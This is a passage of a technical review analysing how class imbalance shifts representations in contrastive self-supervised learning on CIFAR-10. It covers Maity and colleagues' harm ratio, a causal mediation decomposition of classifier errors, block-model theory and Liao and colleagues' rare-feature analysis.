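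They also ran SimCLR with each class cut to 5%, or 250 images (an imbalance ratio of 20). They present these results only as heat maps in the appendix and do not discuss how the ratios differ from those at 1%. The paper therefore clearly describes one severe level of imbalance on CIFAR-10 but says little about how the shift grows as a class becomes rarer.

### Is it a collapse?

Maity and colleagues write that contrastive learning tends to "collapse" the representations of a rare group with those of a common one. A 22% cut in mean distance is much less than a literal collapse, in which the encoder would represent automobiles and trucks identically.

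However, the ratio alone cannot rule out a complete merger. If automobiles and trucks were scattered over the same region, the mean distance between an automobile and a truck would equal the mean distance between two trucks, which is not zero because trucks differ from one another. If that distance were 78% of the distance between the classes in the balanced model, the ratio would still be 0.78.

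The linear probe provides better evidence. It can still tell the two classes apart, so "draws closer" is a better description than "collapses". With balanced labels, the share of automobiles it misclassifies as trucks rises by only 6.2 percentage points when the encoder was trained on few automobiles. If the classes had merged, the probe would do no better than chance and would label about half of the automobiles as trucks.

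A rare class stays as spread out as before or becomes more so. The diagonal of the table, which compares each class with itself, ranges from 1.001 for truck to 1.154 for ship. This rules out neural collapse, which would shrink a class to a single point. One plausible reason for the spread is that 50 images are too few for the encoder to learn what ships have in common, so it places ship images by whatever else they show.

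Under other conditions, the representations of rare classes can literally merge. In *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on three CIFAR-10 classes and made two of them rare. With equal classes, their theory puts the three class means at the corners of an equilateral triangle, where the cosine between any two is −0.5. With 1,500, 750 and 750 images, and negatives drawn from all classes, the cosine between the two smaller classes was about −0.05. With 2,700, 150 and 150 images, it was 1.00, so the two rare classes shared a single point opposite the common class.

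This means the representation-harm ratio fell from 1 to about 0.70 and then to 0, at an imbalance ratio of only 18. But Nguyen and colleagues used class labels to choose the positive pairs, so their training drew together all the images of a class, not just two views of one image. Their representations also had only two dimensions. And two rare classes merged in their experiment, whereas Maity and colleagues' rare class moved towards a common one. The experiment illustrates complete merging but does not replicate the SimCLR result.

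Zhou and colleagues also write that rare classes "passively collapse" in self-supervised learning, but their lemma gives complete merging only in the limit as the ratio of common to rare class size goes to infinity.

### What a t-SNE plot can show

The shift looks dramatic in the first figure of Maity and colleagues' paper, a pair of t-SNE plots. These plots show high-dimensional representations in two dimensions so that neighbours stay close together. In the plot for the encoder trained on few automobiles, the automobiles cluster with the trucks.

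Such a plot is poor evidence of distance. For each point i, t-SNE gives every other point j a share of i's neighbourhood,

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where d is the distance between two representations and σ_i sets the size of the neighbourhood. It then looks for positions on the page that give similar shares. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, point out what happens if one adds the same constant C to every squared distance. The top of the fraction and every term in the sum below it shrink by the same factor, exp(−C/2σ_i²), which cancels. The shares do not change, and neither does the plot.

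Adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot unchanged but can remove almost all the separation between classes. Suppose points in the same class are 1 apart and points in different classes are 2 apart. The silhouette score measures separation by taking the mean distance to the nearest other class, subtracting the mean distance within the class and dividing by the larger of the two. Here it is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 96 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 9.85 and 10, and the score falls to 0.015.

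Bergam and colleagues also prove the reverse, that two datasets with almost identical distances can give completely different plots. This is a reason for caution about Maity and colleagues' figure, which shows plots of two encoders side by side.

A t-SNE plot does contain some information about neighbours. Adding a constant preserves the order of each point's neighbours, and Bergam and colleagues review earlier proofs that sufficiently well-separated clusters stay separate in the plot. Automobiles plotted among trucks are therefore a reasonable hint that many automobiles now have trucks for neighbours. The plot doesn't show how far the automobiles moved, so the ratio is better evidence.

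### Why mean distance is not separability

The ratio has a blind spot of its own. Scale every representation to length 1 and let μ_l be the average of those vectors for class l. The mean cosine distance between two classes then depends only on the two averages:

$$\delta(l,m) = 1-\mu_l\cdot\mu_m$$

A classifier needs to know how far apart the classes are compared with how widely each one spreads. The squared distance between the two averages is

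$$\lVert\mu_l-\mu_m\rVert^2 = 2\,\delta(l,m)-\delta(l,l)-\delta(m,m)$$

so the spread within each class matters as well. Return to the example in which the mean distance between automobiles and trucks falls from 0.5 to 0.39, and suppose the mean distance within each class was 0.3. The squared distance between the averages was 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If the spread of the automobiles grows by 4.1%, as in the table, and that of the trucks stays the same, it becomes 0.78 − 0.312 − 0.3 = 0.168. The distance itself falls from 0.63 to 0.41, or by 35%. A 22% cut in mean distance can thus go with a considerably larger loss of separation.

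A linear probe can also separate two classes with a flat boundary when the average angle between them is smaller. It can use any direction in which the classes differ consistently, even one that hardly affects that angle.

The ratio is a good guide to which class a rare one approaches, but the results for deer suggest that it is a bad guide to how much accuracy the rare class will lose. Making deer rare brought them only 5% closer to horses, the smallest shift of any of the six classes toward its partner. Yet with balanced labels for the probe, deer lost 15.5 points of accuracy, the most of the six, while automobiles lost 9.5.

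### What the design leaves open

Cutting a class to 50 images could cause the shift in two ways. The class becomes a small share of the data, so it seldom affects the loss. More than half of random batches of 512 would contain no image of it. The encoder also sees only 50 distinct examples of the class, however long it trains.

Showing the same 50 automobiles a hundred times as often could separate the effect of the class's small share from the effect of having few distinct images, because it would restore the share without adding variety. If the automobiles' representations still moved towards those of the trucks, the shortage of distinct images would be the cause, and giving rare images more weight would not be enough. Maity and colleagues did not run this control.

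Making only one class rare helps isolate an effect, but most real data has several rare classes. In the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10, horse has 139 images and deer 645, so the class that horses would move towards is itself uncommon. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment raises the possibility that two rare classes would merge with each other instead, but it used labels, and Maity and colleagues' design cannot test this possibility because it has only one rare class.

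The images are only 32 pixels wide. Many details that distinguish an automobile from a truck are faint or missing at that size, which may make the two easier to confuse than in full-size photographs. A ResNet-34 is small by current standards, and it is unknown whether a larger network would keep a rare class further from its neighbour. The experiment gives no reason to expect exactly 22% anywhere else. Maity and colleagues do not state whether they measured the distances on training or test images, and an encoder might place the 50 automobiles it trained on differently from new ones.

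Later experiments also undersampled some classes, but they measured performance rather than where the representations go. *IConE* (2026), which proposes a training method that depends less on the contents of each batch, made half of the classes rare and compared how well different methods performed. *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) kept between a half and a twenty-fifth of the images in chosen classes, which covers milder levels of imbalance. It measured recall, the share of a class's images that a classifier gets right, for the rare classes together and for the worst class.

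Recall shows how much performance on a rare class drops, but not which class its representations move towards. No independent group appears to have repeated the distance measurements. Maity and colleagues used the ratio again to test a proposed remedy, boosted contrastive learning, and adapted it to written biographies.

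## How many of the errors come from the representation rather than from the labelled data?

For the classes in Maity and colleagues' main results, imbalance adds more cases of automobiles mistaken for trucks than of any other error. About 8% of that increase comes from the encoder. The rest appears only when automobiles are also rare among the probe's labels. But even with balanced labels, every rare class in those results still lost between 8 and 16 points of accuracy, and the 8% does not measure how much a better encoder would help someone with few labels.

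### Mixing encoders and labels

When a class is rare in both the pretraining data and the labels, the encoder and the probe each learn little about it. To separate the two problems, Maity and colleagues combined an encoder trained on few images of a class with a probe trained on many labelled images of that class.

The labelled images came from the CIFAR-10 test set, which neither encoder had seen. A random 75% of them was used to train the probe and the other 25% to score it. With balanced labels, the probe trained on about 750 images per class. With imbalanced labels, it trained on only 1% of the rare class's images, or seven or eight. The scoring set always had about 250 images per class.

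With automobile as the rare class, they compared three classifiers:

| Classifier | Automobiles in pretraining | Automobiles among the probe's labels |
|---|---|---|
| ŷ₀,₀ | 5,000 | about 750 |
| ŷ₀,₁ | 50 | about 750 |
| ŷ₁,₁ | 50 | 7 or 8 |

### Total, indirect and direct effects

The comparison is a causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) gives the example of hiring, where an applicant's sex may affect the decision directly, through the employer's prejudice, or indirectly, through the applicant's qualifications.

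Here the cause, or treatment T, is the rarity of a class. The intermediate variable, or mediator M, is the encoder. In the classifier's subscripts, the first number is 1 if the labels are imbalanced and the second is 1 if the encoder comes from imbalanced pretraining. For a rare class k and another class l, Maity and colleagues define the total effect and the natural indirect effect as

$$\mathrm{TE}(k,l) = P(\hat y_{1,1} = l \mid y = k) - P(\hat y_{0,0} = l \mid y = k)$$

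$$\mathrm{NIE}(k,l) = P(\hat y_{0,1} = l \mid y = k) - P(\hat y_{0,0} = l \mid y = k)$$

The total effect is how much more often the classifier mistakes k for l when k is rare in both pretraining and the labels. The natural indirect effect is how much more often it does so when k is rare only in pretraining. "Natural" means the mediator takes the value the treatment would have given it, rather than one the experimenter chose.

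What remains is the effect of the labels, given the damaged encoder:

$$-\mathrm{rNDE}(k,l) = \mathrm{TE}(k,l) - \mathrm{NIE}(k,l) = P(\hat y_{1,1} = l \mid y = k) - P(\hat y_{0,1} = l \mid y = k)$$

The reverse natural direct effect, rNDE, is the change in errors from restoring the missing labels while keeping the damaged encoder. It is called "reverse" because it goes from imbalanced labels back to balanced ones. Restoring labels should reduce errors, so rNDE is normally negative, and the minus sign converts it to the number of errors that scarce labels add.

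### Automobiles mistaken for trucks

For automobiles and trucks, the total effect is 0.798 and the indirect effect is 0.062, which leaves 0.736 for the labels. Of the roughly 250 automobiles in the scoring set, about 200 more are misclassified as trucks when automobiles are rare throughout. If the labels are balanced, the encoder accounts for about 15 of those 200, or 8% (0.062 / 0.798).

The classifier with both kinds of imbalance misclassifies at least 79.8% of automobiles as trucks, so it can get at most about one in five automobiles right.

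Scarce labels affect the probe in two ways, which Maity and colleagues do not separate. First, seven or eight examples are too few to estimate well how the encoder represents automobiles. Second, a linear classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss takes class frequency into account. With 100 truck labels for every automobile label, a representation has to be about 100 times as likely for an automobile as for a truck before the classifier chooses automobile. This is equivalent to subtracting ln 100, or about 4.6, from the automobile score.

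On a balanced scoring set that penalty is a mistake, and adding 4.6 back to the score would remove it without new labels. Labelling more automobiles is therefore not the only way to reduce that 92% of the added confusion, although the shortage of examples is harder to fix. Reweighting the labels also corrects for frequency, but on Maity and colleagues' biography data it removed only part of the harm.

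### What remains when the labels are balanced

The indirect effects also show how much accuracy a rare class loses when the probe has about 750 labels for every class. The probe assigns each image to exactly one class, so the accuracy a class loses equals the net increase in its images assigned to other classes. The table below uses the six-class results in Maity and colleagues' slides. The last column is the remainder, which must have gone to the four classes the slides omit (bird, cat, dog and frog). All figures are percentage points.

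| Rare class | Accuracy lost | To the similar class | To the other four classes shown | To bird, cat, dog and frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 9.1 | 3.2 (ship) | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| ship | 11.8 | 5.6 (airplane) | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| automobile | 9.5 | 6.2 (truck) | 2.7 | 0.6 |
| truck | 7.9 | 4.5 (automobile) | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| deer | 15.5 | 5.5 (horse) | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| horse | 12.8 | 5.6 (deer) | 0.7 | 6.5 |

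These losses are large for a probe with balanced labels. They also help to explain why deer lose the most accuracy even though they move only 5% closer to horses. More than half of their loss comes from confusion with the four omitted classes, all animals, so comparing deer only with horses misses most of it. Deer have several classes they could easily be confused with, unlike automobiles, which have one.

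Maity and colleagues link the largest indirect effect, from automobile to truck, to the largest shift in the representations. Effect and shift are only weakly related across the other pairs. The representations of horses move about three times as far towards deer as those of deer move towards horses, yet the indirect effects are 5.6 and 5.5 points, which are indistinguishable when each run is evaluated on about 250 images per class.

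The indirect effect is larger with SimSiam for some pairs of classes. Maity and colleagues report 0.145 and 0.061 between automobile and truck, 0.111 and 0.072 between airplane and ship, and 0.075 and 0.039 between deer and horse. They do not say which direction each number refers to, but if the order follows the names, the encoder alone raises the share of automobiles mistaken for trucks by 14.5 percentage points, more than twice as much as with SimCLR. The two classes moved less with SimSiam, so the size of the shift does not predict the number of errors across methods either.

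The paper's text gives no total effects for SimSiam, but a total effect cannot exceed 1, so the encoder's share of the automobile-to-truck confusion would be at least 14.5%, compared with 8% for SimCLR. The exact SimSiam figure is less certain than the SimCLR one because there were only three repetitions.

Dogs suffer the least allocation harm of the ten classes when they are rare. Maity and colleagues attribute this to dogs' supposed lack of a similar class. Alternatively, the balanced classifier may already get many dogs wrong, which would leave less accuracy to lose. Comparing the accuracy each class loses with its accuracy under balanced pretraining would help tell these explanations apart.

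### Why 8% may understate the encoder's role

The indirect effect measures how many errors the encoder causes when labels are balanced. Someone with only eight labelled images of automobiles needs to know how many errors a better encoder would prevent while labels remain scarce, and that number can be very different.

Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, gives an invented example in which the share of an effect credited to one factor depends on how it is measured. A training programme raises a pass rate by 46 percentage points, partly by getting students to do more homework. The extra homework without the programme would raise the pass rate by 3.5 points, less than 8% of the total. The programme without the extra homework would raise it by 32 points, so the other 14 points, or 30%, depend on the homework. The two shares differ because homework helps more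 when students are also in the programme.

Damage to an encoder could interact with scarce labels in the same way. Return to the simplified model in which two classes form round clouds, and suppose that imbalanced pretraining moves their centres from D = 4 to D = 3. Assume that the probe locates both centres perfectly and errs only by treating trucks as r times as common as automobiles. The share of automobiles it calls trucks is then

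$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln r}{D} - \frac{D}{2}\right)$$

which gives these error rates:

| Encoder | Balanced labels (r = 1) | Imbalanced labels (r = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (D = 4) | 2.3% | 19.8% |
| Damaged (D = 3) | 6.7% | 51.4% |

The total effect is 49.1 points and the indirect effect is 4.4 points, so the encoder's share is 9%, close to the real result. Yet repairing the encoder while leaving the labels imbalanced would cut the error rate from 51.4% to 19.8%, a reduction equal to 64% of the total effect.

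These numbers are illustrative, and the real interaction might go the other way. With only eight labels, the probe might call almost every automobile a truck even with a better encoder. Jiang and colleagues' few-shot results give some reason to expect the encoder to matter more when labels are scarce, but those experiments cut the labels for every class equally.

The missing evidence is the result from a fourth classifier, with a balanced encoder and imbalanced labels. This would require only one more linear probe on an encoder that Maity and colleagues had already trained. They note that their decomposition is not the standard one, which would use this combination.

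### What the decomposition assumes

*Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) lists four assumptions that mediation analysis normally needs. Three rule out hidden common causes of any two of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome. The fourth, cross-world independence, concerns how the outcome in one situation relates to the value the mediator would have taken in another. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls such assumptions "very strong", though randomizing both the treatment and the mediator rules out hidden common causes.

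Even randomization cannot guarantee cross-world independence in studies of people. As Pearl explains, nobody can give a patient the treatment, see how much aspirin the patient takes because of it, and then return to the same untreated patient. With an encoder, however, researchers can train it on few automobiles, attach a probe trained on balanced labels, and count the errors on the same photographs. They can therefore build the classifier ŷ₀,₁ and measure its behaviour rather than infer it.

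The 8% figure also assumes that a class is equally rare in the pretraining data and the labelled data, at 1% of its usual size. It would not apply to a team that scraped its pretraining images from the web but chose its labelled images carefully.

The mediator is also the whole encoder, so any change in it when automobiles become rare counts towards the indirect effect, including a wider spread of automobile images or poorer features for details such as wheels. The experiment therefore shows that changes in the encoder cause errors, but not that the movement towards trucks causes all of them. The results for deer suggest that this movement accounts for only some of the errors.

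Finally, the method needs an encoder trained on balanced data for comparison. Maity and colleagues could not repeat the analysis on their biography data because its natural imbalance made it infeasible to build a balanced dataset. The same problem will arise with most data collected outside a benchmark.

### Are balanced labels enough?

Maity and colleagues conclude that completely removing the allocation harm requires addressing the harm in the representations. Their results support this for a frozen encoder and a linear probe with about 750 labels per class. More labels would probably reduce the remaining loss, but there is little sign they would eliminate it. In Jiang and colleagues' long-tailed experiment, rare CIFAR-10 classes still lost 6.1 points with 5,000 labels per class.

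Balancing the labels is still worthwhile. For SimCLR, it removes 0.736 of the 0.798 increase in automobiles mistaken for trucks, leaving at most 0.062 of that increase for any repair to the encoder to remove. Where more labels are available, using them to balance the labelled data is the obvious first step.

Balanced labels might also help more if researchers used them to update the encoder (fine-tuning) instead of training only a linear probe. Fine-tuning could move the representations of automobiles and trucks further apart again. Maity and colleagues kept the encoder frozen, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the damage fine-tuning would undo.

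## Why does a rare class move towards a similar one?

When a class has few images, most of the images that look like its members belong to other classes, and contrastive learning draws similar images together. Maity and colleagues give this explanation for why rare automobiles drift towards trucks, and support it with a theorem about a simplified version of the training problem. Liao and colleagues study features rather than classes. In their model, the encoder learns rare features more slowly and more weakly, which could also make a rare class resemble a common one. The theory of Maity and colleagues fits the CIFAR-10 results more directly because it includes similarity between classes, though it predicts that the classes come closer together than they actually do.

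### Images as nodes in a network

SimCLR draws together only views of the same photograph, but this can also pull an automobile towards a truck because views of different photographs can look alike. A tight crop of a wheel and some road could come from either class, and an encoder that moves the representation of one such crop will tend to move those of similar crops from the other class too.

*Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness Against Label Noise* (2022) describes one way to formalise this, the augmentation graph, in which every possible view is a point and an edge joins two views of the same original image. The images of a class then form a connected part of the graph.

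Maity and colleagues use a simpler network called a stochastic block model. Each image is a node, and each node belongs to a block, which stands for a class. Two sets of numbers describe the network:

- π_k is the probability that a node belongs to class k, so a rare class has a small π.
- α_kl is the probability that an edge joins a given node of class k to a given node of class l, so similar classes have a large α between them.

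An edge means that two nodes are views of the same image or of similar images. The loss treats every such pair as a positive pair:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{\sum_j e_{ij}}\sum_{j} e_{ij}\,\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot v_j/\tau)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l}\exp(v_i\cdot v_l/\tau)}$$

Here v_i is the representation of image i, scaled to length 1, and e_ij is 1 if an edge joins images i and j and 0 otherwise. This loss has the same form as SimCLR's, except that an image can have many partners and the denominator covers the whole dataset instead of one batch.

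To make the problem solvable, Maity and colleagues also ignore all but the top of the network and treat its last representations as free variables, a simplification proposed in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2021). Their imaginary encoder can therefore put any image anywhere on the unit sphere, whereas a real encoder has to compute each position from the pixels.

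### The theorem and its two forces

Theorem 3.2 of Maity and colleagues describes the best solution as the number of images grows without limit. It assumes that every class has some edges and that the average representation of each class settles down as the dataset grows. All images of class k then share a single point h_k, and these points minimise

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{k}\pi_k\sum_{l} a_{kl}\,(h_k\cdot h_l)\;+\;\sum_{k}\pi_k\log\sum_{l}\pi_l\,e^{h_k\cdot h_l/\tau}$$

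where

$$a_{kl} = \frac{\pi_l\,\alpha_{kl}}{\sum_m \pi_m\,\alpha_{km}}.$$

The proof first shows that, with enough images, the attraction depends only on the average position of each class. It then uses Jensen's inequality, a standard result about averages of curved functions, to show that scattering a class's images around their average can only increase the repulsion. The best arrangement therefore puts all of a class's images at one point, which is neural collapse within the class. This happens whether or not the classes are equally common.

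The first sum in the objective is attraction. Its coefficient a_kl is the share of class k's edges that lead to class l, which grows with the similarity between the two classes and with the size of class l. The second sum is repulsion, which does not depend on the edges. It pushes class k away from every other class, and more strongly from classes that are large or already close.

An invented example shows how rarity changes the attraction. Suppose a dataset contains automobiles, trucks and frogs. An edge joins two images of the same class with probability 0.8 and an automobile and a truck with probability 0.4, and no edge joins a frog to a vehicle. If the classes are equally common, other automobiles supply

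$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.4} \approx 67\%$$

of the attraction on an automobile, and trucks supply 33%. If automobiles make up 1% of the data and the other two classes 49.5% each, other automobiles supply only

$$\frac{0.01\times 0.8}{0.01\times 0.8+0.495\times 0.4} = \frac{0.008}{0.206} \approx 4\%.$$

When automobiles are rare, trucks supply 96% of the attraction on an automobile image. Any one automobile is still twice as likely as any one truck to have an edge to that image, but there are nearly 50 times as many trucks. For trucks, the share of attraction that comes from automobiles falls from 33% to 1%.

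Trucks also repel automobiles more strongly when they make up half the data, but there are just as many frogs, which repel automobiles too. The two large classes settle on almost opposite sides of the sphere, so their combined repulsion barely pushes automobiles towards either side. The edges between automobiles and trucks then determine which side the automobiles end up on.

Minimising the objective numerically for this example gives the following cosines between automobiles and trucks. The last row uses a weaker link between the two classes.

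| Automobile–truck link probability | Temperature τ | Cosine, equal classes | Cosine, automobiles at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1 | −0.14 | 0.63 |

The result depends strongly on temperature. The classes almost merge at τ = 1, but at τ = 0.5, a common setting for SimCLR, the cosine distance between them shrinks by only about 23%. The measured figure for automobiles on CIFAR-10 was 22%, but the agreement is a coincidence because the link probabilities are invented.

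### What happens without links between classes

Earlier theory mostly assumed that all classes are equally common and differ from one another in the same way. *Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of that work, calls the assumption of equal class sizes critical to the analysis up to then.

In the block model, this special case has no edges between classes. Attraction then acts only within each class, and repulsion alone decides where the classes go. For a contrastive loss that uses labels, Fang and colleagues proved that K equal classes form a simplex, with a cosine of −1/(K − 1) between every pair. No arrangement can keep all pairs further apart. If every pair of K unit vectors has cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

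$$K + K(K-1)\,c,$$

which cannot be negative, so c cannot be lower than −1/(K − 1). *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves the same arrangement for another loss that uses labels, again on balanced data.

In the example above, automobiles and trucks had a cosine of 0.67 even when the three classes were equal in size, because the edges between them drew them together. Without those edges, the cosine between any two classes would be −0.5. A similar pair can therefore be close even in a balanced dataset, and rarity brings it closer.

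Unequal class sizes break the symmetry even when no edges join the classes. Nguyen and colleagues saw two rare classes merge on a dataset where the common class had 90% of the images and each rare class had 5%. If two images are drawn at random, the chance that the first is from the common class and the second is from a particular rare class is 0.9 × 0.05, or 4.5%. The chance that the first is from one particular rare class and the second is from the other is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Separating a rare class from the common one therefore counts 18 times as much in the loss as separating the two rare classes. The loss is lowest when both rare classes are at the same point, directly opposite the common one.

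Nguyen and colleagues prove that rare classes must merge under InfoNCE, a loss of the same type as SimCLR's, once the common class holds at least 92.92% of the data and the other classes are equally rare. The threshold applies to any dataset with three or more classes and any number of negatives. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since their two rare classes had already merged at 90%.

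The classes do not always merge, however. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that if no coordinate of a representation can be negative, and there are at least as many coordinates as classes, the best arrangement puts all classes at right angles to each other, whatever their sizes. The effect of imbalance therefore depends on which outputs the network can produce as well as on the loss.

Using labels in the loss does not by itself avoid the problem. *Rethinking Representation Geometry in Supervised Contrastive Learning under Long-Tailed Data* (Jeong, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows that several losses that use labels, including some designed to balance the classes, fail to produce a regular simplex because they still depend on the number of images per class.

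Repulsion can explain why rare classes merge with each other, but not why rare automobiles move towards trucks rather than frogs. The block model explains this through the edges between classes. Without them, a rare class would not move towards one common class rather than another. The model's objective also includes the size effect, so one could solve it for a dataset with several rare classes, where both the edges and the size effect would matter. Maity and colleagues solved it only for three classes, one of them rare.

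### The simulation

Maity and colleagues first tried the model on simulated networks with three blocks, where the only edges between blocks joined the first and second. They cut the first block from 64 nodes to 16 and then to 4, and used 30,000 steps of gradient descent to find the best positions for the nodes. Within each block, the nodes ended up at almost the same point.

| Nodes in the first block | Cosine, first and second | Cosine, second and third | Harm ratio from the cosines | Harm ratio in the paper |
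|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.52 | −0.87 | 1 | – |
| 16 | 0.70 | −0.99 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.83 | −1.00 | 0.354 | 0.35 |

With 16 nodes, the representation-harm ratio should be (1 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.625. The paper's 0.48 is probably an error, since it equals the balanced distance, 1 − 0.52. With the corrected ratio, the distance falls more gradually, by about 38% after the first cut and 65% after the second.

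The change in the cosines can also be described as the common class moving towards the rare one. In the balanced network, the first and second blocks are each about 150 degrees from the third. If the three points stay in one plane, the rare first block ends about 146 degrees from the third and the common second block ends at 180 degrees, so the common class moved more relative to the third block. The harm ratio cannot distinguish these descriptions because it measures only the distance between two classes.

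Maity and colleagues then solved the group-level objective directly for a range of class sizes. When the link probability between the similar classes was 0.4, the classes' points became identical once the rare class made up less than 2⁻⁶ (about 1.6%) of the data. When the link probability was 0.1, the points stayed distinct even at such small shares.

For this weaker link, Maity and colleagues put the cosine below zero, which is hard to reconcile with their objective. If two equally large classes sit on opposite sides of the sphere, their repulsion doesn't push the rare class towards either one, so even a weak attraction should leave it nearer to the class it resembles, though the two may not merge. The cosine of 0.63 in the last row of the worked example illustrates this.

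### How well the block model fits CIFAR-10

The model correctly predicts the direction of the shift for all six classes in Maity and colleagues' main results, if one accepts their choice of similar pairs. But they did not estimate link probabilities from the images, so the model can explain the pattern afterwards but cannot predict how far a particular class will move.

Estimates might also explain why deer moved only 5% closer to horses while horses moved 15% closer to deer. If deer images also have edges to cats, dogs and birds, the attraction on a rare deer class would be split among several classes. The probe's errors are consistent with this, since more than half of the accuracy lost on deer came from mislabelling them as animals other than horses.

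The simulation produced a much larger effect than the real experiment. Cutting a block to a sixteenth of its size reduced the harm ratio to 0.354, whereas cutting the automobile class to a hundredth reduced it only to 0.78. Weaker links between real classes, a lower temperature and the limits of a real network could all contribute to the difference.

The model also wrongly puts every image of a rare class at one point. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the rare classes stayed as spread out as before or became more spread out.

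Finally, the theorem describes the vectors to which the loss is applied. In SimCLR, these are the projection head's outputs. The linear probe uses the encoder's output instead, which may be arranged differently.

### How a network learns rare features

The block model describes only the best final arrangement, not how training might reach it. Liao and colleagues follow the weights of a small network during training. Their model has features instead of classes, and some features appear in the data more often than others.

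They represent each input as a sequence of tokens, where a token is a vector

$$x = Mz + \xi.$$

M is a matrix with d orthogonal columns, each representing one feature. The vector z records which features are present and how strongly. Most of its entries are zero, so this is called a sparse coding model. The last term, ξ, is random noise, which can be larger than the signal. Feature j is present with probability proportional to its frequency ε_j. Two inputs form a positive pair if they contain the same features with the same signs, and negatives are independent of each other.

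The network has one attention layer, which mixes information between tokens, followed by a layer of m neurons. Neuron i has a weight vector w_i and responds to a feature to the extent that w_i points in that feature's direction. The weight vectors start out random, so each one initially points slightly towards many features. Training then goes through three stages.

**Growth.** Each step multiplies a neuron's component along feature j by at least roughly

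$$1 - \eta\lambda + \eta C\,\epsilon_j\,\frac{\log\log d}{d},$$

where η is the step size, λ is the strength of weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and C is a constant. Components in directions that contain only noise do not grow. Because growth compounds, a modest difference in frequency has a large effect. If a common feature grows by 1% per step and one half as frequent grows by 0.5%, then after 200 steps the first has grown 7.3-fold and the second 2.7-fold.

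Liao and colleagues call neurons "lucky neurons" if their random starting weights happened to point strongly towards one feature and only weakly towards every other. During the specialisation stage, a lucky neuron aligns more and more with its feature. Other neurons can pick up the same feature, but mixed with other features.

**Convergence.** The average training loss becomes small, and each neuron ends up with a set of dominant features. Theorem 3.1 gives three results about this final state:

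- The strength with which a neuron represents feature j lies in a range whose upper and lower limits are both proportional to ε_j/ε_max, where ε_max is the frequency of the most common feature.
- The number of dominant features in one neuron is at most of order d to the power 1 − (ε_min/ε_max)², where ε_min is the frequency of the rarest feature.
- For each feature, the number of neurons that specialise in it alone is at least of order m · d to the power −(ε_max/ε_min)².

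The exponent in the last result comes from the random starting weights. A feature that grows slowly needs a larger head start to dominate a neuron, and the chance of a large head start falls quickly under a normal distribution. Fewer neurons therefore have a large enough head start when the frequencies are more unequal.

Suppose there are 100 features and a million neurons. Ignoring constant factors, the second and third results give these limits:

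| Common-to-rare frequency ratio | Most features mixed in one neuron | Guaranteed specialised neurons per feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1.2 | 4 | 1,300 |
| 1.41 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.73 | 22 | 1 |
| 2 | 32 | 0.01 |

When the common feature is only twice as frequent as the rare one, the theorem no longer guarantees even one specialised neuron. A larger network would restore the guarantee, so Liao and colleagues conclude that imbalanced data require larger models. With this many features, the network would need 100 million neurons for the guarantee to hold at this ratio.

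These figures are limits, but Liao and colleagues sometimes treat them as the actual quantities. They write that imbalance reduces the number of specialised neurons, but the theorem shows only that the guaranteed minimum falls, and the actual number might stay well above it. Likewise, a higher upper limit on mixing does not prove that neurons mix more features. Even the result about strength is loose. At a frequency ratio of 1.41 in this example, the top of the range is about 100,000 times the bottom, so a rare feature could still end up stronger than a common one.

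The guarantee becomes meaningless at high ratios. If a feature occurred only in automobiles, cutting automobiles to 1% of their images would make the feature roughly 100 times rarer. The exponent would then be about −10,000, and no possible network would have enough neurons for the bound to guarantee anything.

### Evidence from synthetic features

Liao and colleagues' experiments on synthetic data provide the better evidence that rarity reduces specialisation. They varied the rare feature's frequency between 0.1 and 1.0 and trained each configuration 100 times. As the feature became more common, more neurons aligned with it, and the strongest alignment increased. In related tests, a linear model trained on the representations also made smaller errors.

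A small network with 24 neurons and nine features, five common and four rare, illustrates mixing. Neuron 0 aligned strongly with one common feature and hardly at all with the rest, while neuron 10 aligned moderately with two common features and one rare one. Liao and colleagues list seven specialised neurons as examples, all of which specialise in common features. The two rare features they mention appear only in neurons that also respond to common ones. The list is incomplete, but it matches the pattern they expected.

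The experiments on photographs, from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, measured probe accuracy, mainly to test pruning, a remedy that temporarily removes the weakest neurons during training. They did not include a search for specialised neurons, so the claims about individual neurons rest on the theorem and the synthetic data.

### From rare features to a rare class

A class is a set of features that tend to occur together. Liao and colleagues assume that features are independent, so their theorem cannot show one class approaching another, but it suggests how this could happen. Trucks and automobiles both have wheels and appear on roads, so those features stay common when automobiles become rare. A feature that only automobiles have, such as the shape of a sedan's roof, becomes rare along with them. If the encoder learns that feature weakly, it will represent automobiles mostly by what they share with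 trucks.

A small calculation shows the possible effect. Suppose a truck has one shared feature and one of its own, each with strength 1, and an automobile has the same shared feature with strength 1 and its own with strength s. If the features are at right angles, the cosine between the two is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+s^2}}.$$

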